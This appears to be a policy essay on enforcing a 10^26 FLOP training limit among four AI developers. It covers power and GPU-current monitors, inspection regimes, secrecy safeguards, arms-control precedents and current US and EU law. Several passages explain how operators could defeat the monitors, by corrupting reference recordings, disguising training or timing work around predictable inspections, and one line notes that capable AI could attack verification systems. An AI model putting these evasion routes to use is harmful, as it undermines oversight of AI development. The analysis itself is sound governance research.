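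If detection worked as well at a real facility, it would strongly deter cheating. In the earlier calculation, a penalty worth only a quarter of the gain from cheating was enough when the chance of detecting it in time to stop the run reached 80%. An alarm on the first day of a 29-day run would leave plenty of time to stop it.

But nearly all of the 13% of runs that escaped detection would have done so however long the test continued, so a developer that knew in advance which runs the detector misses could evade it more often than these odds suggest. Kimpson and colleagues also name an important kind of concealment that they did not model.

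In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the most effective way of hiding training took 93% more compute to produce an equally good model. At that rate, the 29-day run in the example would take about 56 days, which would make cheating less attractive and give others more time to notice it. The increase may be different for a frontier model, which is far larger.

The detector responds to any steady rhythm in the right range, and some kinds of large-scale inference have one. A more basic problem is that the four developers' rule allows each of them to carry out declared training runs of any size and undeclared ones below 10^26 FLOP, and the detector cannot tell which job produced a rhythm or how much compute that job used. The detector would be most useful at a cluster whose operator had declared it to be for inference only.

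Measuring total electricity use would not easily fill this gap. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson et al., 2026), a later study by the same three researchers, found that power use limits hidden computing much more tightly once inspectors can re-run the declared work. Re-running a job shows how much electricity it should have used, which leaves less room for anything else.

### A sensor on one chip

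That later study, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), used real measurements from a sensor that recorded the current supplied to a single Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. Gargiulo and Kulp had already distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, using a similar sensor and labelled examples of training. Kimpson instead gave the monitor only recordings of permitted work, and it flagged anything that looked different. This approach suits a rule that operators must declare all their work, because inspectors don't have to predict how a developer might disguise its training.

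The test included 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, hidden among ordinary inference. The monitor found all 188, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The result is impressive for one chip running a small model, but the operator in the test did not adapt its concealment to the monitor, which a determined violator would do.

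The monitor depends on reference recordings of permitted work. If the recordings leave out a permitted job, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly whenever that job runs, so inspectors learn that something is wrong. A corrupted reference is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are making the recordings, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms on permitted work, so inspectors can't distinguish it from a working monitor by its alarms.

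An innocent mistake can have the same effect. In one test, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle time, but those used to train the monitor on normal activity did not. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work.

Inspectors therefore need to supervise the recordings and occasionally test the monitor with work they know is training. Such a test would have exposed the mistake, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. But Kimpson found that a monitor with a corrupted reference could pass this test and still miss disguised training. Recordings should also span several days. When Kimpson used short recordings from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

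### How many alarms inspectors would face

One alarm every 8.8 hours is manageable for one chip. If the same rate applied to 1,000 separately monitored chips, the number of alarms each day would be:

1,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 2,700

Checking 2,700 alarms at ten minutes each would take about 450 hours, or a day's work for more than 50 people. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 alarms a day.

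The real alarm rate could be much lower or much higher. Kimpson's single alarm came during 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. The monitor raised no alarms during permitted inference, but that test lasted less than half an hour, too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 busy chips would produce about 150,000 alarms a day.

The regulator could remove most of this burden by pooling the signals from many chips and responding only when many raise an alarm at the same time. It can ignore isolated alarms because nobody can train a frontier model on a handful of chips. Reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year at 40% utilisation takes about 8,000 H100s. Suppose each chip raises a false alarm every 8.8 hours on average, each alarm lasts ten seconds, and the chips' false alarms are independent. Among 1,000 chips, five would then be in alarm at the same moment slightly less than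 once a day, and ten almost never.

Chips in one cluster are not fully independent, so a software update or a surge in customers' requests could set off hundreds of false alarms at once. The regulator would have to find out how often this happens at a working site before deciding how many simultaneous alarms should prompt an inquiry.

A meter on the whole building combines the signals automatically. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, wrongly flagging 1% of five-minute samples would still produce almost three false alarms a day at each site. Their longer test did far better. If a regulator restarted it every day at 140 large data centres, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about one false alarm a week across all of them.

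Stricter thresholds offer a smaller improvement. Kimpson's single-chip monitor still found every episode when the alarm rule was somewhat stricter or looser, so the rule can be adjusted a little. But the best-disguised training only slightly exceeded the threshold, and a much stricter one would have started to miss it. Because a large run lasts for weeks, the regulator could also wait for repeated alarms, though it would then discover a violation later.

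Even a genuine alarm from this monitor would show only that a chip had done something undeclared. The monitor reacted just as strongly to undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares its alarms to anomalies in nuclear safeguards, which lead to an investigation but do not by themselves establish a breach. A regulator whose authority is disputed has particular reason to investigate first, because a developer could easily challenge a penalty based only on an alarm.

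### Six overlapping layers

Since every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose using several that fail for different reasons. They describe six layers, three technical and three dependent on people.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most detailed view of what chips do | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
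| Network taps | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors, with re-running | Some versions fit existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
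| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Others cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues designed these layers for agreements between states. A domestic regulator would probably have to do without the last one, because spying on companies would deepen the distrust the scheme is meant to overcome. The other five would still make a violation hard to hide. A developer that tampered with its chips' reports would also have to explain the power readings, and even if it fooled all the instruments, it would still have to keep its engineers from reporting it.

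Overlap also lets the regulator catch more violations without making more false accusations. Suppose two independent methods each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of honest clusters in a month.

| The regulator responds when | Violations caught | Honest clusters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either method raises an alarm | 99% | About 2% |
| Both methods raise an alarm | 81% | 0.01% |

It could ask questions after a single alarm but make an accusation only when both methods agreed. Like the figures for the hidden-cluster searches, these figures assume that the methods' errors are independent. If the same contractor installed the network taps and the power sensors, a developer could defeat both by bribing that contractor.

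Advanced AI might weaken several layers of verification at once. For example, a model good at finding software flaws could help a developer attack both the chips' reports and the network taps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms to resist highly capable AI adversaries.

Baker and colleagues believe that six separate layers are achievable, and they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. They base this on a review of earlier work, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis rather than on a working system. They expect that developers will be able to get round the technical layers until research advances substantially. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance much sooner.

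### From the laboratory to the data centre

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI hardware, on a scale from ready now to speculative. The methods international treaties need most, such as counting operations inside chips and proving how a developer trained a model, were generally the least mature, though physical inspection was an important exception. Ansari thought domestic reporting rules could work with existing tools, mainly cloud companies' records, identity checks on customers and software that sorts jobs by type.

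That view is reasonable if most operators cooperate. But developers that expect one another to cheat need stronger evidence than an ordinary reporting rule provides, and the sorting software is ready only for cooperative operators. The four developers would therefore face some of the shortage that Ansari describes for treaties, even though they all work in one country.

The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and some of the evidence is newer than the ratings. In April, Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training. By late November, there was one estimate for simulated facilities and another for a single real chip.

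Neither estimate comes from a working data centre, where thousands of chips share a power supply, customers' demands change by the hour, and an operator may have months to study the monitor. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter but did not yet have the equipment. Until someone does such a study, the results of 96%, 87% and 188 out of 188 justify running trials, but a regulator should not use them as its detection probability when setting penalties.

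Ansari advises governments to fund the immature methods instead of passing laws that assume they already work, because unenforceable duties damage the regulator's credibility. A regulator starting now could count chips, seal unused ones, demand logs and protect whistleblowers. It could also install power meters, at first only to learn what normal work looks like at each site and how often the meters raise false alarms.

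## Inspection rights and the protection of secrets

A power meter or a network tap helps a regulator only if inspectors are allowed to install it and follow up on what it records. Each of the four developers wants inspectors inside its rivals' clusters but has reasons to keep them out of its own. Those reasons may be innocent, because an inspector with enough access to check a training run could also learn how the developer trains its models.

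### Four kinds of inspection

A routine inspection compares a registered site with its entry, under a plan the operator knows about. In a short-notice inspection, the inspectors choose the moment and give little warning. A challenge inspection answers a specific suspicion, usually one that somebody outside the inspectorate has raised, and it can take place at a site that isn't in the registry. Continuous inspection relies on instruments that stay on site between visits. Treaties use these terms in different ways, but for the four developers they could work like this:

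| Type | Who triggers it | Notice | What inspectors may examine | What a refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | The regulator, under a published plan | One or two weeks | Chip counts, serial numbers, seals, cabling and past logs | A breach of the duty to register |
| Short-notice | The regulator, at random or after an alarm | A day at most | The same, plus the jobs running on arrival | A breach in itself, because delay can destroy evidence |
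| Challenge | A rival, an insider or another agency, through the regulator | A few hours | Whatever would settle the stated suspicion, at any site | The operator must disprove the suspicion in another way |
| Continuous | Nobody, since the instruments always run | None | Only what the instruments measure | A gap in the readings counts as an alarm |

Inspectors can also visit the developer's offices. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inspections of data centres, which establish a site's size and hardware, from inspections of developers, which could include interviews, audits of training records and perhaps a review of the code. An office visit would probably expose far more of the developer's secrets than a data centre inspection.

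A party may refuse inspection to protect other secrets, so a refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* how Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of its Special Security Office after the 1991 Gulf War. Senior American officials concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, but it had suspended its programmes by 1996. The Special Security Office, which had earlier concealed those weapons, also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters against him.

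Protecting developers' secrets better makes a refusal to admit inspectors stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is cheating. It expects a cheating developer to refuse entry 90% of the time, and an honest developer worried about its secrets to refuse 30% of the time. A refusal then raises the probability of cheating only to 25%. If better safeguards cut the honest developer's refusal rate to 2%, a refusal would raise that probability to 83%.

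### How often inspectors would have to visit

Assume that inspectors arrive at random times and always recognise a violation if they arrive while it is under way. With an average of n visits a year, the chance of at least one visit during a 29-day run is:

1 − e^(−29n ÷ 365)

A visit on the 28th day leaves little time to respond, so the last column counts only visits in the first half of the run.

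| Visits a year | Chance of a visit during the run | Chance of a visit in its first half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 15% |
| 12 | 61% | 38% |
| 20 | 80% | 55% |
| 40 | 96% | 80% |

In the earlier calculation, deterrence required a 20% chance of detection with a heavy penalty and an 80% chance with a light one. With the heavy penalty, four visits a year to each site would be enough if a visit late in the training run still counted. With the light penalty, it would take about twenty. Twenty visits to each of 140 large sites is 2,800 a year, or about 54 a week, so a regulator with weak penalties would need a big inspectorate or good instruments.

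It is optimistic to assume that inspectors always recognise a violation. If they recognised it only half the time, they would have to visit twice as often for the same result. Wasil and colleagues think that inspections of data centres could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Advance notice makes detection even harder. Engineers save copies of a model throughout training, so an operator with a day's warning could stop the run, load permitted work and resume after the inspectors had left.

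Predictable visits deter much less. If inspectors come on the first of every month, a developer can start a 29-day run as soon as they leave and finish before they return. Twelve such visits would never catch a developer that planned around them, whereas twelve random visits would have a 61% chance of catching it. Evenly spaced visits would work very well if the developer didn't know the dates, because the gaps would be barely longer than the run, but it would recognise the pattern after a few months. If the dates are random, the developer can't use past visits to predict the next one. Predictability was also behind Rehman's complaint that the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits need not be unannounced.

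A legal limit on visits can also make them predictable. If the law allows four visits a year and inspectors have used all four by September, the developer knows it could break the rules until January without being inspected.

### Why an agreement can fail when both sides want it

More frequent and more thorough visits would reassure rivals, but they would also reveal more. Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict is the main reason arms control is rare. Their argument has five steps:

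1. Arming is expensive, so both sides would gain from an agreement to limit it.
2. Each side will cheat unless the other is likely enough to notice, so the agreement needs a minimum level of transparency.
3. Spies and satellites may not provide that much, in which case the side under scrutiny has to let inspectors in.
4. Inspectors also see things that would help the other side in a conflict. Above some level of access, the other side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement.
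5. If the minimum for detecting cheating is higher than the maximum that is safe, no level of access works and the agreement fails.

On a scale of access from 0 to 100, rivals might need 60 to be confident of catching a violation, while anything above 40 would give away too much. No level of access would then meet both requirements. A safeguard that raised the safe maximum to 70 would make an agreement possible without requiring more trust. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing useful to a rival, some level of access would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

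The historical cases fit the argument well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They could not agree to limit air and land forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how low its military stocks had fallen. The claim that the Iraq War would have been avoided without this trade-off is harder to accept, since it depends on what both governments would have done otherwise.

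### When permitted and prohibited uses look alike

How much access inspectors need depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which they call integration. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access, and if the technology is also widely used, that access exposes more unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and states failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in it, including drones and cyber weapons.

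Nuclear technology shows that having both civilian and military uses does not by itself rule out inspections. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, but nuclear facilities tend to be separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They accepted inspections anyway, partly because proof that West Germany wasn't building a bomb gave Moscow less reason to attack.

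Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and they call the challenges of controlling it insurmountable. Their prediction is about telling military AI from peaceful AI, which might require access to the system's inner workings. The four developers' rule depends on how much computation a training run used, whatever its purpose. This is easier to determine, although the same chips can carry out one forbidden run or many permitted jobs. Integration remains a serious problem because a large cluster may hold several customers' work at once. A cluster that one developer uses for a single run would be much easier to inspect than one that also serves banks and hospitals.

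### What changes between companies

Much of Coe and Vaynman's argument carries over to the four developers. Some access is necessary, because outsiders can't easily see what a data centre is computing. But the machines that show how large a run was also contain the model itself, so the evidence is kept in the same place as the secrets. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend their formal model to two sides that can both arm, and the main results still hold. Inspecting all four developers equally would therefore not remove the problem, and the leader would have the most to lose.

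One difference is that a regulator sends the inspectors, not a rival. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether each side had complied. In practice, both sides must believe that the third party will report cheating and that nobody will steal what it learns.

Companies can also sue rivals that use stolen methods, whereas a state that loses a secret through an inspector has few remedies. The threat of a lawsuit should make a rival's promise not to exploit a leak more credible. But the company would have to prove that the rival had not made the same discovery itself, which is difficult when several laboratories work on the same problems.

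A third difference makes inspections harder. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when a state succeeds in arming itself, because it wants to use its new strength in negotiations. A developer might instead keep a forbidden model secret and use it to speed up its own research. In a simplified form of their condition, cheating does not pay over one period when:

chance of losing the agreement × value of the agreement ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying

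Suppose the agreement is worth 1, an attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, success would bring a gain of 2, and trying costs 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.3. If success is immediately public, inspectors need only a 12.5% chance of noticing an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If success can stay hidden, they need a 37.5% chance. These numbers are invented, but in general a rival needs more inspection when success can stay hidden.

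### Secrets in a cluster and how to protect them

A developer's secrets do not all need the same protection.

| What an inspection could expose | How a rival could use it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run or sell a copy of the model | On-site analysis |
| Training methods | Repeat an advance without paying for the research | Managed access |
| Schedules | Release a competing model first | Yes-or-no outputs |
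| Capacity limits | Attack when the developer cannot meet demand | Neutral inspectors |
| Customers | Approach them with a better offer | The operator's right to see what leaves |

Stolen weights would do the most immediate damage, because a thief would have the finished product, so inspectors shouldn't be able to take them away. Inspectors can do the hashing and re-running described earlier inside the building and leave with only the result. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre, checked by both sides, that would run computations without revealing the private data behind them. The paper concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. This is more encouraging than the same forecast for ideal conditions, because it assumes that training spreads easily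 across many sites and that some of the work is highly secret.

Managed access protects training methods by limiting what inspectors see. The operator may cover screens, close off rooms or withhold source code, but it must offer another way to answer the inspectors' questions, because otherwise it could use managed access to refuse inspection. If inspectors can't read a job's code, for example, the operator might let them check the job's size against the network logs.

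While negotiating the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to inspect with a yes-or-no output. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. Coe and Vaynman describe what replaced them at one missile plant, a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Inspectors of a computing cluster might similarly report only whether any undeclared job had passed 10^26 FLOP. They would need dates and chip counts to work this out, but their answer would not reveal either.

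Inspectors will learn some things they must not repeat, such as that a developer is running short of chips. The regulator could bar them from holding shares in any of the companies and from working for a rival for a year or two after they leave. It might also employ specialists from outside the industry, though most people who understand frontier training have worked for one of the developers or hoped to.

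The last safeguard lets the operator examine everything that leaves the site. The operator could check, for example, that a usage report lists customers by code rather than by name. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) goes further with a requirement he calls filterability. The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected company should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it is unproven that this would work for a whole system facing a hostile state.

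An operator's right to review the records that inspectors take off site should not let it block them, since it could then call every damaging record a trade secret. If the operator objects to a record's release, a sealed copy could stay on site while an independent party settles the objection. Inspectors should also choose their samples without telling the operator in advance, so that the developer does not learn what to hide.

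### What a clean record gives away

Daley's most serious objection to these safeguards is that individually harmless answers can together reveal secrets. A series of compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory starts large experiments, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. Rivals can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that technologies such as small satellites and AI may improve monitoring without making arms control easier, because the same information can be used for both monitoring and spying.

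A regulator can protect the secrecy of a developer's computing capacity quite well by reporting less often. Suppose it announced each day whether a declared run had passed 10^26 FLOP, and a rival knew when the run had started. If the answer changed from "no" to "yes" after 29 days, the rival could infer an average speed of 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the regulator reported only once, after 90 days, a "yes" would tell the rival only that the developer had used the equivalent of at least 32,000 H100s.

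Developers need to hear about rivals' violations quickly if they are to respond in time. The regulator could receive readings every day, publish a routine statement every three months and alert the other developers at once if it found a violation. Without an alert, they would know only that the regulator had found no violation so far.

Daley fears a loop in which companies worried about leaks restrict the data, the remaining uncertainty leads others to demand more access, and those demands make the companies more worried. That seems a real danger when each round needs new consent. The danger would be smaller if the rules fixed what inspectors may collect and allowed new demands only after a test had shown that the existing data missed a realistic form of cheating. Daley recommends something similar, with agreed threat models and independently repeated tests.

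### Three inspections or seven

The negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests show how hard it can be to agree on the number of inspections. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained events in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in 1960, then withdrew the offer in 1961 and said that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies", according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was again offering two or three, and the United States was asking for seven.

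The American number had an arithmetic behind it. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, who had led the American delegation, recalled asking for one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists put these at no more than 60 a year, which gave twelve inspections. American scientists thought there were more, which could have raised the figure to as many as twenty. If inspectors chose at random among 60 events and always recognised a test, their chances would have been:

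| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 43% |
| 7 | 12% | 74% |
| 12 | 20% | 91% |

Seven inspections would have deterred a series of tests much better than three, but neither number would have done much to deter a single test. Daley concludes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. This is mostly right, because although the count of unexplained events was a scientific matter, nothing in seismology made one in five the correct share to inspect, and the American figure later fell to seven.

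Part of the dispute was over what counted as an inspection. Dean rejected "invitational" inspections, which would have left it unclear whether inspectors had a right to enter. He also warned that a quota of two or three would amount to one, because his side would never want to be left with none. In an April 1963 letter, carried in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*, President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan suggested a quota covering several years. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reported that the figure was believed to be 30 over seven years. If the inspecting side always kept one inspection in reserve, a quota of four a year would let it use 21 over seven years, while a pool of 30 would let it use 29.

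Fear of spying was clearly an obstacle, but it wasn't the only one. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precautions on the inspectors' journey to a site, and acknowledged that a suspicious event near a secret defence installation would be a real problem. The two sides also misunderstood each other. Khrushchev thought Dean had indicated two to four inspections, while Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. They also couldn't agree on whether to settle the number or the procedures first. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

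The four developers should give inspectors a right of entry from the start and agree on the safeguards before the number of visits. If a limit is necessary to prevent harassment, a pool of visits covering several years would be better than an annual quota. The number of extra visits could also depend on the number of unexplained alarms, as Dean proposed for earthquakes, though the developers would argue about what counted as an alarm.

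### A right that nobody used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a far stronger right. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

Managed access makes this right tolerable by letting the inspected state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical analysis to whether particular substances are present. Logging off computers is a sensible precaution in a chemical plant, but inspectors at a data centre need to examine the computers themselves. A compute rule would therefore have to protect the contents of a job while letting inspectors check its size and duration.

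The timetable for chemical weapons inspections would also need to change for AI. The inspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let it into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime for trucks carrying away chemicals, but an operator could erase the traces of a training run in those five days without anything leaving the building. The regulator would need hashes of the logs from before the notice to detect any later deletion.

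No state requested a challenge inspection in the first two decades of the Chemical Weapons Convention. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has used its right to demand an inspection of another member, even after the chemical attacks in Syria, which had joined in 2013. Those attacks make it hard to believe that deterrence fully explains why the right has gone unused. States more likely hold back because a request is a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks reckless and the accused can cite the result as evidence of innocence. A developer would face the same risk, and might also expect its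 rival to demand an inspection in return.

The regulator could reduce this risk by receiving suspicions in confidence and deciding for itself whether to act. If it already made random visits at short notice, a visit prompted by a rival's suspicion would look like any other. The regulator would need some evidence before acting, as it would with reports of hidden clusters.

### What competition law lets rivals learn

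The convention also allows the state that requests an inspection to send an observer, if the inspected state agrees. If developers adopted the same rule, the observer would be a competitor's employee, whose presence in the data centre could expose secrets and would create a problem under competition law.

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals that harm competition, and sharing information can be part of such an agreement or evidence of one. Companies that know one another's capacity, release dates and customers can more easily divide a market or hold back output. The main provisions are Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

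Sharing the information through an inspector may still be unlawful. In 2015, the EU's highest court upheld fines against AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings and supplied sales data for a cartel of plastic-additive makers, even though the consultancy did not sell additives itself. An auditor that passed one developer's training schedule to another could face a similar accusation.

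Until 2023, American authorities' guidelines for health care, which companies in other industries also followed, offered a rough guide to safer exchanges. They protected surveys run by a third party if the data was more than three months old and came from at least five companies, no company accounted for more than 25% of any figure, and nobody could identify an individual company's data. The four developers would not meet the five-company minimum.

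A regulator that collects information under a statute is in a stronger position than an auditor the companies hire, because companies that report to the regulator are obeying the law rather than making an agreement among themselves. The statute would still not entitle them to use the regulator's reports to coordinate prices or product launches, which is another reason for the regulator to keep capacity, schedules and customer names confidential.

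Violation alerts are the difficult case because telling three developers that the fourth has carried out a forbidden run gives them valuable commercial information, but they need it to decide whether to continue their own restraint. The statute could require the regulator to send an alert stating which developer broke which rule and whether the run has stopped.

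## What gives a regulator authority to inspect

None of the main American or European rules on frontier AI gives anyone a right to enter a training cluster or measure what it is doing. A new law could create that right, but a developer that rejected the standard behind the law, or the way officials applied that standard, might still fight the law in court or hide its work.

### Four parts of an accepted authority

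A regulator's authority to inspect has four parts. The first is legal power, which means that a valid law entitles this regulator to demand this kind of access from this company. The second is an agreed standard, a rule that both sides read the same way, so a developer knows before starting a training run whether the run is prohibited. The third is fair procedures, which give developers a hearing, treat rivals alike and let someone independent correct mistakes. The fourth is the ability to leave a developer worse off if it refuses entry or cheats.

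A regulator can have some sources of authority without others. The US National Transportation Safety Board is respected for its investigations of air crashes, but it can only recommend changes, not fine airlines. Nvidia can reportedly deny partner status to cloud companies in Southeast Asia that stay out of its location system, although no legislature gave it authority over them. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the closest American law has to an agreed standard, but none has given its officials a way to measure that figure. In the 1970s, American workplace-safety inspectors had a statute, detailed standards and fines, but they lost the right to enter without a warrant because the Supreme Court found their procedure inadequate.

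A weakness in one part can also undermine another. A vague standard or an unfair procedure gives a court grounds to overturn a penalty, which reduces the penalty a developer expects to face.

### What existing rules allow

| Instrument, and its status in December 2026 | Legal power | Standard | Procedure | Cost of a violation | Right to enter or measure a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 reporting proposal (revoked; never finished) | A 1950 defence law | Reports above 10^26 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | Public comment on the proposal | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | None proposed |
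| EU AI Act (Commission's powers in force since August 2026) | EU statute | Notification at 10^25 FLOP, then duties to manage risk | Hearing before a fine; review by a court | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but access to documents and the model |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | State statute | Mostly the developer's own safety framework | Lawsuit by the Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
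| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State statute | The developer's own framework, plus registration | Lawsuit, or a hearing for registration penalties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | State statute | The developer's own framework | Independent audit, paid for by the developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No, but the auditor sees internal material |
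| White House Accord (voluntary) | None | Each company's own controls | Outside auditor and board committee | None | No |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest to creating a cluster registry. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports on large training runs and on the location and total computing power of large clusters. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report each quarter whether they were doing anything above the reporting thresholds or planned to within six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions.

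The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law for securing military supplies, and critics doubted that the law covered routine reporting by AI companies. The Act lets the government inspect "premises or property" when necessary to enforce it, but Commerce proposed only to ask for information. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and Commerce never finished the rule. A developer deciding whether to hold back for several years could not have relied on a registry that a new president could end immediately.

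The EU AI Act gives a regulator firmer authority to inspect. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model through its public interface or its source code, appoint outside experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

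These powers concern the model, so they help the Commission examine a training run it already knows about but are much less useful for finding one that a developer has concealed. A separate EU law on product safety lets national authorities enter business premises to check products, but it is poorly suited to training runs because the resulting model may never go on sale. The Commission can penalise an American developer that sells in Europe, but it has no power to send inspectors into a data centre in Texas, so it would need American cooperation to count the chips there.

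### Three state laws and a register of developers

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours. It also requires large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services by 1 January 2027. This requirement seems similar to the registry in the four developers' example.

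The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* registers companies rather than hardware. A developer files a statement of its names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and renews it every two years or when something material changes. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. That would help a regulator add up clusters under the same beneficial owner, but the statement doesn't have to list any clusters. Under the Act, the office may consider further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps ask for a list of sites, though it would still need a separate power to visit them.

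A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for the rule. The Attorney General can also sue for larger fines over missing documents, false statements and failures to follow a framework. Even these fines would do little to enforce a compute rule. If an undeclared run were worth $100 million to a developer, a $3 million fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least about 97%, assuming that discovery stopped the run.

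New York has been preparing to enforce the law. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the registration portal is open. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The Paypers reports that a spokesperson would not say how the state would act against companies that fail to register. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review safety frameworks, which should give the state some technical expertise of its own.

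Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year from 2028. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state with such a requirement, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Under the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, to help keep the auditor independent. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, but to protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on site and may restrict note-taking and copying.

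This is a modest form of managed access, and an inspectorate could borrow much of it. Its weakness is that the developer redacts the auditor's report before sending it to the state. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. An auditor could therefore fully describe a serious problem, and the regulator might still receive a report with the important figures blacked out. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a court might obtain it later, but probably not in time to stop a 29-day training run.

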